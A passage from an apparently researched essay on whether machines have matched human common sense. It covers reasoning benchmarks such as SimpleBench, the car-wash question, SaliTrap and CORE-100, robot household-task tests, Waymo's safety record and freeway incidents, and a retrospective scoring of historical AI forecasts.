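Fable 5 took the lead among models in June 2026, as the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko recorded, but people were still ahead. The title of the benchmark's page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, was still accurate. The scores for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra Pro come from the leaderboard of 8 September 2026, as reproduced in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026).

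The human score of 83.7% is only a rough estimate. It comes from nine native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, who each answered 25 questions, for a total of 225 answers. Even if all nine were equally good, chance alone would give the score a margin of error of about five points either way, so any model that scores between about 79% and 88% is roughly level with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was already just inside that range in early 2026, and Fable 5.1 has not clearly gone beyond it.

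SimpleBench is also harder for people than the Winograd schemas were meant to be. Levesque wanted sentences that people understand without noticing a difficulty, but people get about one SimpleBench question in six wrong. The test partly measures careful reading, so a model can match the average person while misreading questions about as often. Still, the 2026 result is more convincing than the one from 2019, because the questions are new and varied and the leading models were not built for this one task.

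### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, someone asked an easier question on the social network Mastodon. They wanted to wash their car, and the car wash was 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) records that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking.

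The question closely resembles McCarthy's trip to the airport, but nobody states the rule about where the car has to be, and the short distance suggests a different rule. On the forum Hacker News, where the post drew 943 comments, some people identified the question as a case of the frame problem.

In a follow-up test by the company Opper AI, only five of 53 models answered correctly every time. A model's answer could also depend heavily on its other instructions. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials when its instructions contained only a structured method for reasoning. When the same method was part of a longer set of instructions written for a real product, the model recommended driving in six of 20 trials or in none, depending on the version.

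*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced SaliTrap, a collection of 1,145 requests with the same sort of hidden problem. For example, someone wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, fill up an electric car at a petrol station, or buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Each request includes numbers that could prompt a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't produce a plan anyway.

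Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models, with 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. Adding more numbers to a request made models less likely to pass. In some failures, the model mentioned the problem and then carried on. When GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, recognised a trap, it still went along with the request 86% of the time.

These poor scores don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues gave each draft request to a strong model, and if it spotted the trap, another model rewrote the request to hide the trap better. They kept drafts that had caused a failure. They also gave no score for people, some of whom would surely miss a well-hidden trap among a lot of figures. SaliTrap is good evidence that many models have this weakness, but it doesn't show much about how far they are behind people.

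Wu and colleagues also asked the models about the same facts without the surrounding task. The models usually answered correctly, so they had the knowledge but had failed to use it. Brachman and Levesque defined common sense as the effective use of everyday knowledge. By that definition, a model lacks some common sense if it can explain what a slotted spoon is for but plans to carry water in one.

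### Right for the wrong reason

A model that answers "drive" may recommend driving every time, whether or not the car is needed. To check, *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a second question in which the hidden requirement no longer applied. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk.

They first looked inside seven models whose weights anyone can download. They measured how strongly each model preferred walking to a car wash at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop as a comparison. The preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the need to bring the car only lowered it by a roughly constant amount. If a model had treated the car as essential, the distance to the car wash would have made no difference. Six of the models recommended walking to a nearby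 car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and three kilometres. The seventh recommended driving at every distance, but mainly because its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee shop was ten metres away.

Li and colleagues then built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday choices. The two versions in each pair differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp when someone has to move it. This uses the main idea of the Winograd schemas, and the preparation addressed several of the old complaints. Five people judged every version, and a pair was kept only if at least four of them agreed on each answer and two other checkers agreed that nothing else had changed, which ruled out 41 of the 141 candidates. Li and colleagues also finalized the questions before giving them to any model.

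Li and colleagues scored each model by its selectivity:

*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

Here *p*<sub>A</sub> is how often the model chooses the more cautious action, such as driving, when the hidden requirement applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> is how often it does so when the requirement doesn't apply. A perfect model scores 1, while a model that always recommends driving scores 0, even though it would get full marks on an ordinary test.

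| | Cautious when necessary | Cautious when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| *People* | *96%* | *10%* | *0.87* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched people, and the margins of error for the next three models also include the human score. If anything, the comparison slightly favors people, because Li and colleagues used the same human ratings to choose the questions and to measure how well people did. GPT-5.4 did much worse than its 92% suggests, because it often applied a requirement that was not there.

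Results on the pairs also cast doubt on easy remedies. Wu and colleagues reported that a few extra instructions substantially improved results on SaliTrap. Li and colleagues found an instruction that raised GPT-5.4's score by nine points on questions where a requirement always applied, but it did not improve the model's selectivity on the pairs. The instruction had apparently made the model more cautious without making it more sensible. Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score on the car wash question is similarly weak evidence, because a model that always answered "drive" would have received the same score.

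### Do current models still get these wrong?

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reported in May that some models still suggested walking to the car wash, and that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly failed one school-level arithmetic problem that people also get wrong. The article compared such errors to human cognitive biases and suggested they were getting harder to find. It added that they would probably do little harm in longer tasks, where a model has more chances to detect its mistakes.

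The SimpleBench scores support the first part of this. Errors on particular questions also tend not to last. In 2025 the newsletter AGI Friday reported that the leading models miscounted the fingers in a picture of a six-fingered hand. A year later, *Fable Falls On Its Face* reported that the latest GPT and Gemini models counted correctly. Claude Fable 5 did not, but it answered correctly at every setting when a reader gave it the same picture, and Claude Opus 5 also counted six.

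The car-wash studies tested no models newer than the first half of 2026, so they do not show how the models of December 2026 would answer. Asking those models the same question would no longer be very informative, because thousands of people have discussed it online and a new model may have been trained on the answer, just as earlier ones may have been trained on the Winograd schemas. A new question with the same structure, asked with and without the hidden requirement, would be a much better test.

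### Dating the tie

Machines matched people in late 2019 on short questions that people answer without effort. That date depends on accepting a system trained on thousands of practice questions and a test set that had been online for years. Anyone who objects to the training can use 2020 instead, when GPT-3 did nearly as well without practice questions.

Language models matched people in 2026 on questions written to expose the models' weaknesses. The leading models entered the human range on SimpleBench early in the year and passed the human average by September, and most of the models near the top matched people on CORE-100 at around the same time. 2026 is the better date for a general claim that machines match people on written tests of common sense, because the same models did so on varied questions without training for one format.

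Both dates apply to English and, to some extent, to American life. In one Winograd schema, Bob has paid Charlie's college fees, and the reader must judge whether Charlie is ungrateful. The answer is less obvious in a country where college is nearly free. Translators had to drop eight sentences from the Portuguese version of the collection. A model may match people in one language and culture well before it does in another.

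The choice of test can move the date for a single model by more than a year. DeepSeek R1, first released in January 2025, is close to the human score on CORE-100. On SimpleBench, the leaderboard lists it at 31%, and a later version at 41%, both at most half the human score. On SaliTrap it avoided fewer than a quarter of the traps. All these figures are averages, and few of the tests measure whether a model will give the same answer tomorrow, whatever else is in the conversation, as an adult who understands why the car has to be at the car wash would.

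## How well do machines handle everyday physical tasks?

A language model could pass every written test of common sense and still be unable to fetch anything from a shop. In 1973 Michie used such an errand to explain why he did not count the Apollo spacecraft's guidance program as artificial intelligence, although he called it a masterpiece. He compared its prepared routines to the reflexes of an insect. Fairly simple equations describe everything that matters in the program's world, so the programmers could prepare a routine for every probable situation on the way to the Moon and back.

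Michie thought going down to the tobacconist and back was much harder. The stairs may be swept, unswept or blocked. The front door may be open, shut or locked, and the weather bright, dull, wet or windy. These make 36 combinations before the shopper meets anyone in the street. He rated exploring Mars as slightly easier than the errand, because a vehicle there has no "other autonomous beings" to worry about.

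The errand sounds easy because a lifetime of practice has made everyone a "Grandmaster", in Michie's word, at moving about and handling things. Machines had very little of this skill in 1973. A robot at Stanford could assemble a car's water pump from two main pieces, a gasket and six screws, and programs at Edinburgh could stack rings on pegs.

Hans Moravec later made much the same observation, now called Moravec's paradox. Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* says that high-level reasoning takes an AI system very little computation, while basic sensing and movement take a lot. Moravec attributed this to evolution, since sight and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought over a much shorter time. I. J. Good had similarly guessed in 1962 that an artificial lizard would be the hard part. Michie's explanation is more encouraging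 for robot builders, because machines can also practise.

The claim that reasoning takes little computation now looks doubtful, given how much language models use. The claim that machines find physical tasks harder than reasoning has held up better. By late 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, but in a test of household tasks that November, no language model got a robot to put even one piece of laundry into a washing machine.

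### Laundry, dishes and a toy piano

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested language models on ten household and light industrial tasks. The models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. Details such as a tune or the height of a shelf also changed, so a model could not succeed just by repeating a movement that had worked before.

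The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. The total hides a sharp split between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. Astra also never failed to play the tune on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus, or fit a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Those four tasks would account for 40 of its 61 successes, which leaves 21 out of 60 for the other six:

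- playing a checkmate on a real board;
- carrying a box to a shelf;
- putting a dish in a dishwasher;
- loading laundry;
- pouring water through a coffee dripper;
- watering plants.

All the models together got five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts.

An adult would probably rank these tasks quite differently, since many people cannot use an abacus and almost anyone can load a washing machine. But piano keys and abacus beads keep their shape and stay in place, while a shirt changes shape whenever someone picks it up. RAND's automation panel expected robots to be doing housework on a large scale by 1990.

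The instructions told the models where to put the laundry, so their trouble with it was almost certainly not due to a lack of knowledge. Anthropic found in 2026 that a language model's success with a robot depends heavily on how researchers connect the two. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but they completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned the movements. This suggests that they often know what to do but cannot turn that knowledge into precise movement. They lack an important part of common sense if it includes physical skill, as Michie thought, but the laundry test counts little against them if it means only drawing everyday conclusions.

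### Brackets in a factory and T-shirts in a laboratory

Robots do much better when the task is narrow and the surroundings are orderly. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it as the company's most capable model of this kind. In a trial, it worked on car production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026). One model kept track of the whole job while another controlled the arms and hands.

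The robot succeeded 96% of the time. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long each took or whether it kept up with the line, so it is hard to tell how close this is to a worker's performance. If the figure means that one bracket in 25 goes wrong, somebody would have to check the containers. A factory is also much more orderly than the rough surroundings in which Simon expected people to keep their advantage.

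DeepMind's laboratory results give a better idea of the range. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) compares the new model with an earlier one on particular tasks:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

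The scores depend a good deal on the robot and the set-up. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives 32% for a dustpan task with the previous generation, so the zeros do not mean that no robot could do these things before. The same July results show that a robot's skill can be uneven. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, and it picked things up more reliably from a shelf (76.3%) than from the floor (45.7%).

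The company XDOF tests two-armed robots on 16 tasks, 30 times each, and has people mark every fumbled grip and collision. Several of the tasks need some everyday understanding of objects as well as skill. For example, the robot has to pull a towel towards itself to get a toy that is out of reach, or tilt a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

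Most of these systems had some chance to practise, and the amount matters when judging their success. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the designer of a set of household challenges, which robots met much sooner than he had expected. He thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but robots at the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras as sensors. To teach such a task, a person steers the robot through it by remote control hundreds of times, and a model then learns from the recordings. This supports Michie's idea that practice explains much of human skill. But an adult who has spread butter can spread peanut butter without hundreds of lessons, so a robot's success on a rehearsed task is weak evidence that it can do an unfamiliar one.

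Robots are now improving very quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks and reports the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. General language models ranked first and second in the report, ahead of every system designed only for robots. Playground projects that if the pace since September continues, the best system will complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test within a year, at about $12 per task.

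Three months is a short period from which to project a whole year. Playground also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Its threshold is well below an adult's performance at housework, and few people would keep a robot that dropped one plate in five while loading the dishwasher.

### McCarthy's car

In 1974, McCarthy hoped for a car that would drive itself to any destination someone keyed in. Children, old people and disabled people could use it. It could also go to the store by itself to pick up an order its owner had placed by telephone, a task similar to the errand Michie described but without stairs. McCarthy expected researchers to apply AI to driving fairly soon, while RAND's panel had predicted automated highways and self-steering cars sometime between 1990 and 2010.

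Waymo, a sister company of Google, now runs the closest thing to the car McCarthy wanted. It provides more than half a million rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, so the empty travel that McCarthy wanted for servicing and shopping is now routine. The cars still cannot go to "any destination", because Waymo operates in only 15 metropolitan areas.

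McCarthy also required the car to drive more safely than the best human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. According to these figures, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the reduction in injury-causing crashes at 841, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,025.

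A company has an interest in such figures, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. People do not report every small bump to the police, so the researchers counted only crashes that a driver would normally report. According to Carrier Management (2026), they judged 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles to be that serious. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles without a human driver.

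Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reports. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind these figures, found the largest difference in rear-end crashes: Waymo's cars ran into the back of other cars 91% less often than human drivers did, though they were hit from behind only 40% less often. Results also varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

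Waymo's cars are clearly safer than the average driver on the roads they use. It is less clear that they meet McCarthy's standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. A careful, experienced driver would also crash far less often than average, and neither set of figures compares Waymo with such a driver.

### Three cars in a construction zone

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving "an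 imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it on 11 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country too.

It had stopped them once before, in May, for much the same reason. In a June recall report, the company described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. It made changes and gradually resumed the service from late July, but the cars kept entering work zones.

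The ban is consistent with the safety record. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the November incidents, so they don't add to the crash figures, though they may have endangered road workers. The incidents also happened in an unusual situation. Most crashes happen in ordinary traffic, where a car that never gets tired or distracted has a large advantage, and a driver can be excellent there but handle rare situations badly. The safety figures probably also include little freeway driving, because Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, after the period that the insurance institute studied.

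It is harder to say whether the cars lacked common sense. They may have failed to see the cones at night, which would be a problem with their sensors or vision, or they may have seen the cones but not inferred that the road beyond was closed, as almost any adult driver would. The department's conditions for lifting the ban cover both possibilities, since Waymo has to prove that its cars can reliably detect such hazards and respond to them.

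The traffic break looks more like a failure of common sense. The car had apparently detected the patrol cars, since it tried to get around them, but it treated them as slow vehicles to overtake. A person who had never seen a traffic break would probably guess that police driving in front of all the traffic wanted it to stay behind them. The repeated entries into work zones may reflect the same failure. A human driver who understands why a closed lane is dangerous does not need a separate correction for each new arrangement of cones, though some drivers ignore the cones anyway.

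Remote staff can help a Waymo car that runs into trouble. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that for this reason there are "a lot of human components behind the scenes". The staff supply some of the common sense, as physicians did for MYCIN. But the car must first detect that it needs help, and a car that drives confidently into a closure has failed to do that.

### How far would a machine get on Michie's errand?

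None of these tests covers the whole trip to the tobacconist, but machines can now do several parts of it. A language model can plan the trip, ask for the tobacco and understand the answer. In simulation, it can also guide a robot across an unfamiliar room. Legged robots have been able to climb stairs for years. Driverless cars can handle other road users, which Michie thought made the errand harder than Mars, and they have fewer crashes than human drivers. A driverless car could also collect the order if someone in the shop put the package on the seat.

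Machines are much less reliable at the parts of a task that need hands. A robot can put a key in a lock after hundreds of demonstrations, but it may not be able to open a stiff lock that is new to it. It might get a packet from a shelf three times out of four, but would probably fail if the packet fell on the floor.

A robot could do each part of the errand well and still often fail to complete it. Suppose the trip has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each one 96% of the time, as DeepMind's robot did with its brackets. If one failure ends the trip, the robot gets home with the tobacco 66% of the time. To complete 96% of its trips, it would have to succeed at each step about 99.6% of the time.

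People also make mistakes at individual steps. They drop coins and try the wrong key, but then they pick up the coin or try another key. Michie included recovering from a failed plan among his seven requirements for a working model of intelligence. A robot that could do this well would not need to get almost every step right the first time. But it would need to detect that something had gone wrong, which Waymo's cars did not do in time on the freeway.

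## Which forecasts came close, and why did the others miss?

Machines can do some parts of Michie's errand and not others, which makes the early forecasts hard to score. Most forecasters never specified which adult abilities a machine had to have. Their target has at least three readings, with different results:

- On written tests, machines drew level with people in 2019 if short pronoun questions are enough, or in 2026 if the questions have to be varied.
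- In everyday physical tasks, machines had not drawn level by December 2026.
- Across the full range of adult abilities they had not drawn level either, because that range includes loading a washing machine.

Machines would probably fall short of the full range even if physical work were excluded. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, but that people still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results.

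### The forecasts in one table

"Early" in the table means that the predicted date was earlier than the machine's arrival. Some gaps are ranges, such as 39–46 years, because the date for written tests could be 2019 or 2026. "At least" marks a gap that is still growing. Physical tasks and the full range share a column because machines had reached neither. The table omits the 1970 quotation attributed to Minsky in *Life* because he denied it.

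| Forecast | Target | Date | What machines had done by then | Written tests | Physical tasks; full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Chess champion | 1967 | Played chess below master level | 30 years early | 30 years early |
| Good, 1959 | Useful artificial brain | 1979 | Matched experts in a few narrow fields | 40–47 years early | At least 47 years early |
| Simon, 1960 | Any work a man can do | 1980 | Prescribed for meningitis as well as specialists | 39–46 years early | At least 46 years early |
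| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may" surpass people | 2016 (his death) | Got 58% on pronoun questions | 3–10 years early | At least 10 years early |
| Good, 1962 | Artificial baby Newton | 1978 | Identified some chemicals better than chemists | 41–48 years early | At least 48 years early |
| RAND panel, 1964 | IQ score above 150 | 1990 | Could not reliably read the questions | 30–36 years early | Does not apply |
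| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Beaten the chess champion | 19–26 years early | At least 26 years early |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | 1997 | Beaten the chess champion | 22–29 years early | At least 29 years early |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | Reasoned from facts that people wrote by hand | 25–32 years early | At least 32 years early |
| Lighthill, 1972 | No highly general system | Before 2000 | Beaten the chess champion | Right | Right |
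| 1972 poll, median | Adult human level | 2022 | Matched people on pronoun questions | 3 years late to 4 years early | At least 4 years early |
| McCarthy, 1977 | Human-level AI | 1982–2477 | (Range still open) | Right | Still open |

Forecasts with dates before 2001 were wrong under any interpretation of human-level common sense. Simon's was about four decades early even if a machine only had to work out what pronouns refer to. The interpretation matters most for forecasts with dates close to the present. Minsky's 1961 forecast gave the time frame as "our lifetime", and a student who heard it at 20 would turn 85 in 2026. For that student, the forecast was right about written tests but remains open for the full range of common sense.

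The written-test column makes Good's forecasts of an ultraintelligent machine look more accurate than they were, because a machine that scores as well as an ordinary adult is still far from surpassing the cleverest people. Lighthill was right on every reading, but his forecast covered only 28 years, and he declined to discuss what would happen after that.

The later forecasts were closer in proportion to the waits they predicted. Simon and Newell expected a chess champion in 10 years, and it took 40. On written tests, Simon predicted a wait of 20 years and Good predicted 16, counted from 1962, but both waits were about 60 years. Minsky predicted 30 years from 1967, and the wait was at most 59. Good's later forecast was 24 years from 1970, and the wait was at most 56. When they made these later forecasts, both men had seen a decade of slow progress.

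### Scoring the 1972 poll

In the poll that Michie reported, the 20-year mark fell in 1992. Nothing that existed then could hold an ordinary conversation or run a household errand, so the 27% who had expected adult human-level intelligence by that year were wrong on every reading. The 50-year mark fell in 2022, and here the answer depends on the test:

| Reading | When machines drew level | Group it favours |
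|---|---|---|
| Short written questions | 2019 | 20 to 50 years (32%) |
| Varied written questions | 2026 | More than 50 years (42%) |
| Everyday physical tasks | Not by December 2026 | More than 50 years (42%) |
| Full range of adult abilities | Not by December 2026 | More than 50 years (42%) |

The largest group therefore wins on three readings out of four. It wins partly because its answer had no upper limit.

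If forecasts are scored by distance instead, the winner is the poll's median answer of 50 years, or 2022. That was within four years of either date for written tests. If machines match adults at all mental work by 2030, it will have been no more than eight years off, still far closer than Simon's or Good's forecasts. However, Grace (2015) noted in *Michie and overoptimism* that the poll seems to have offered only five possible answers, so someone who expected to wait 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

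Grace also pointed out in 2015 that almost three-quarters of the answers had not yet proved wrong. Since 2022, that has been true only of the 42%, unless answering pronoun questions is enough to vindicate the middle group. It probably isn't, because the poll asked about a "computing system" with adult intelligence, which need not have hands but must surely do more than work out what a pronoun refers to.

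### Household robots and the chess champion

Simon and Newell's chess prediction is easy to score because everyone agrees on who the world champion is. They missed by thirty years on any reading. They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem by 1967, and scoring that depends on what counts as "important". A strict judge could hold out for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would put the miss at 59 years so far, while a lenient judge would accept some earlier result.

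The RAND panel's items vary even more, because several of them combine an easy task with a hard one.

| Item | Panel's median | Lenient verdict | Strict verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | About 40 years early, since good machine translation became common in the late 2010s | The same |
| Automated interpretation of symptoms | 1979–1990 | On time, since MYCIN did this in the 1970s | Early, since MYCIN needed a written summary and never worked on a ward |
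| Robots for refuse, housework and sewers | 1979–1990 | 12–23 years early, counting robot vacuum cleaners from 2002 | At least 36 years early, since robots still cannot reliably do laundry |
| IQ score above 150 | 1990 | 30 years early | 36 years early |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | About right, counting cars that keep their distance from the car ahead | At least 16 years early, since there are still no automated highways |

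Both verdicts on the IQ machine are estimates. Until large language models arrived around 2020, no program could read the questions well, and a machine that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis could presumably manage an IQ test. Even the date by which the panel saw a 90% chance, estimated at about 2011, was too early.

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* cites several forecasts from 1964, apparently RAND's, as examples too vague to judge. One was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Gordon and Helmer had settled this with a definition in their questionnaire, but the short version that people repeat leaves it out.

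Besides often being vague, old forecasts rarely come with a simple baseline for comparison, such as a poll of educated people at the time. Without one, nobody can tell whether RAND's experts did better than other educated people would have. As far as Open Philanthropy could tell, the organisers of even the best-known long-range studies never went back to check their results.

### What studies of old forecasts found

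Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to check such forecasts using a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950. Ninety-five gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert and 13 of the 33 others. Critics have suggested that this range suits forecasters because it is close enough to make their work seem important but too far off to embarrass them during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the joke that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years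 of the forecaster's expected death.

They found the same pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, and took it as a sign that newer forecasts might share the old errors. This is weak evidence, because only predictions with dates before 2012 could have failed by then. The failures were therefore bound to include few predictions that looked far ahead.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person arrived at a date, not whether that person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Good and Moravec therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups, and Darrach, the reporter from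 *Life*, seems to have counted as an expert.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. He called the data "incredibly sparse", but they suggest that people working on AGI are the most likely to predict it in about twenty years.

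Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases, including Dreyfus's criticism and the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident, that explicit models do better than expert judgement, and that every kind of prediction should be stated with more uncertainty. The case studies help explain why these predictions went wrong, but five famous examples cannot show how often ordinary predictions do.

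The 1972 poll is the best reason to doubt that early experts were mostly overoptimistic. More than sixty people answered it, while Grace counted only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the database. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently entered the whole poll as one prediction. The poll's median estimate of fifty years was also longer than the thirty to forty years given in almost all the later surveys Grace knew of.

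Muehlhauser's study reached a similar conclusion by a different method. He judged that there was real hype about human-level AI, which peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how much there was, for instance by quoting Simon's twenty-year forecast without its context. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, and his collection contains only three published forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992.

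He also warned about the sources of such collections. Of the 65 individual forecasts he examined, five were by the field's founders, 18 by a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and 23 by people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had paid for the search, and one of its founders belonged to the circle of futurists. A search among people in other fields might have turned up quite different dates.

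Forecasts are subject to selection bias even before anyone collects them. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies two likely biases towards early dates: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic forecasts are more likely to be published. AI Impacts still considers such forecasts fairly informative. Some collections make the selection problem much worse. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, sorts forecasts into "falsified" and "open", so it has no category for those that came true. It also attributes the *Life* quotation to Minsky.

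### Why the dates were too early

Biased samples explain why the famous forecasts look worse than the average one, but not why Simon, Good and Minsky were wrong. Hindsight makes it easy to judge them unfairly. *AI prediction case study 1*, a version of the Dartmouth chapter in the 2014 paper, tries to judge the workshop's proposal by what McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM knew when they wrote it in 1955. They asked for ten people and two months, and thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one large problem, such as getting machines to use language or to improve themselves.

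The plan was reasonable. The researchers divided the work sensibly and recognised that exhaustive search would be too slow. They had spent years turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and had no strong reason to think that language would be different. Computers were already doing calculations that only gifted people could do, so it seemed natural that understanding a sentence, which any child can do, would be easier.

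That assumption was wrong because people don't notice most of their own skill. The mistake explains why forecasters expected advances in the order they did, such as RAND's household robots before its IQ machine, and why the physical reading is still the hardest to meet. It explains the dates less well, since Good realised that an artificial lizard would be the difficult part and still chose 1978.

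Success on small problems explains the forecasters' confidence better. Danny Hillis remembered that AI seemed to be growing explosively when he visited MIT as a first-year student in 1974. When he joined the laboratory a few years later, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", and the same methods failed on larger problems. The forecasts fit this pattern, since the boldest date from the years when programs were proving their first theorems, and by 1972 the most common answer in the poll was more than fifty years.

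Vague targets have caused a lot of argument about who was right, but they are not why some predicted dates were too early. The chess prediction had a very clear target and still missed by thirty years.

The method a forecaster expected to work matters more. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which is a known amount of hard work, from insight, which is a new idea. People can estimate grind fairly well, as Lenat did when he forecast the labour that Cyc would take. They are very bad at estimating when somebody will have an insight. Armstrong and Sotala give the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date. Simon and Newell treated intelligence as grind because they thought they already had the main idea. Hand-written programs turned out to be the wrong idea, so estimating how long they would take to write could not predict when machines would have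 common sense.

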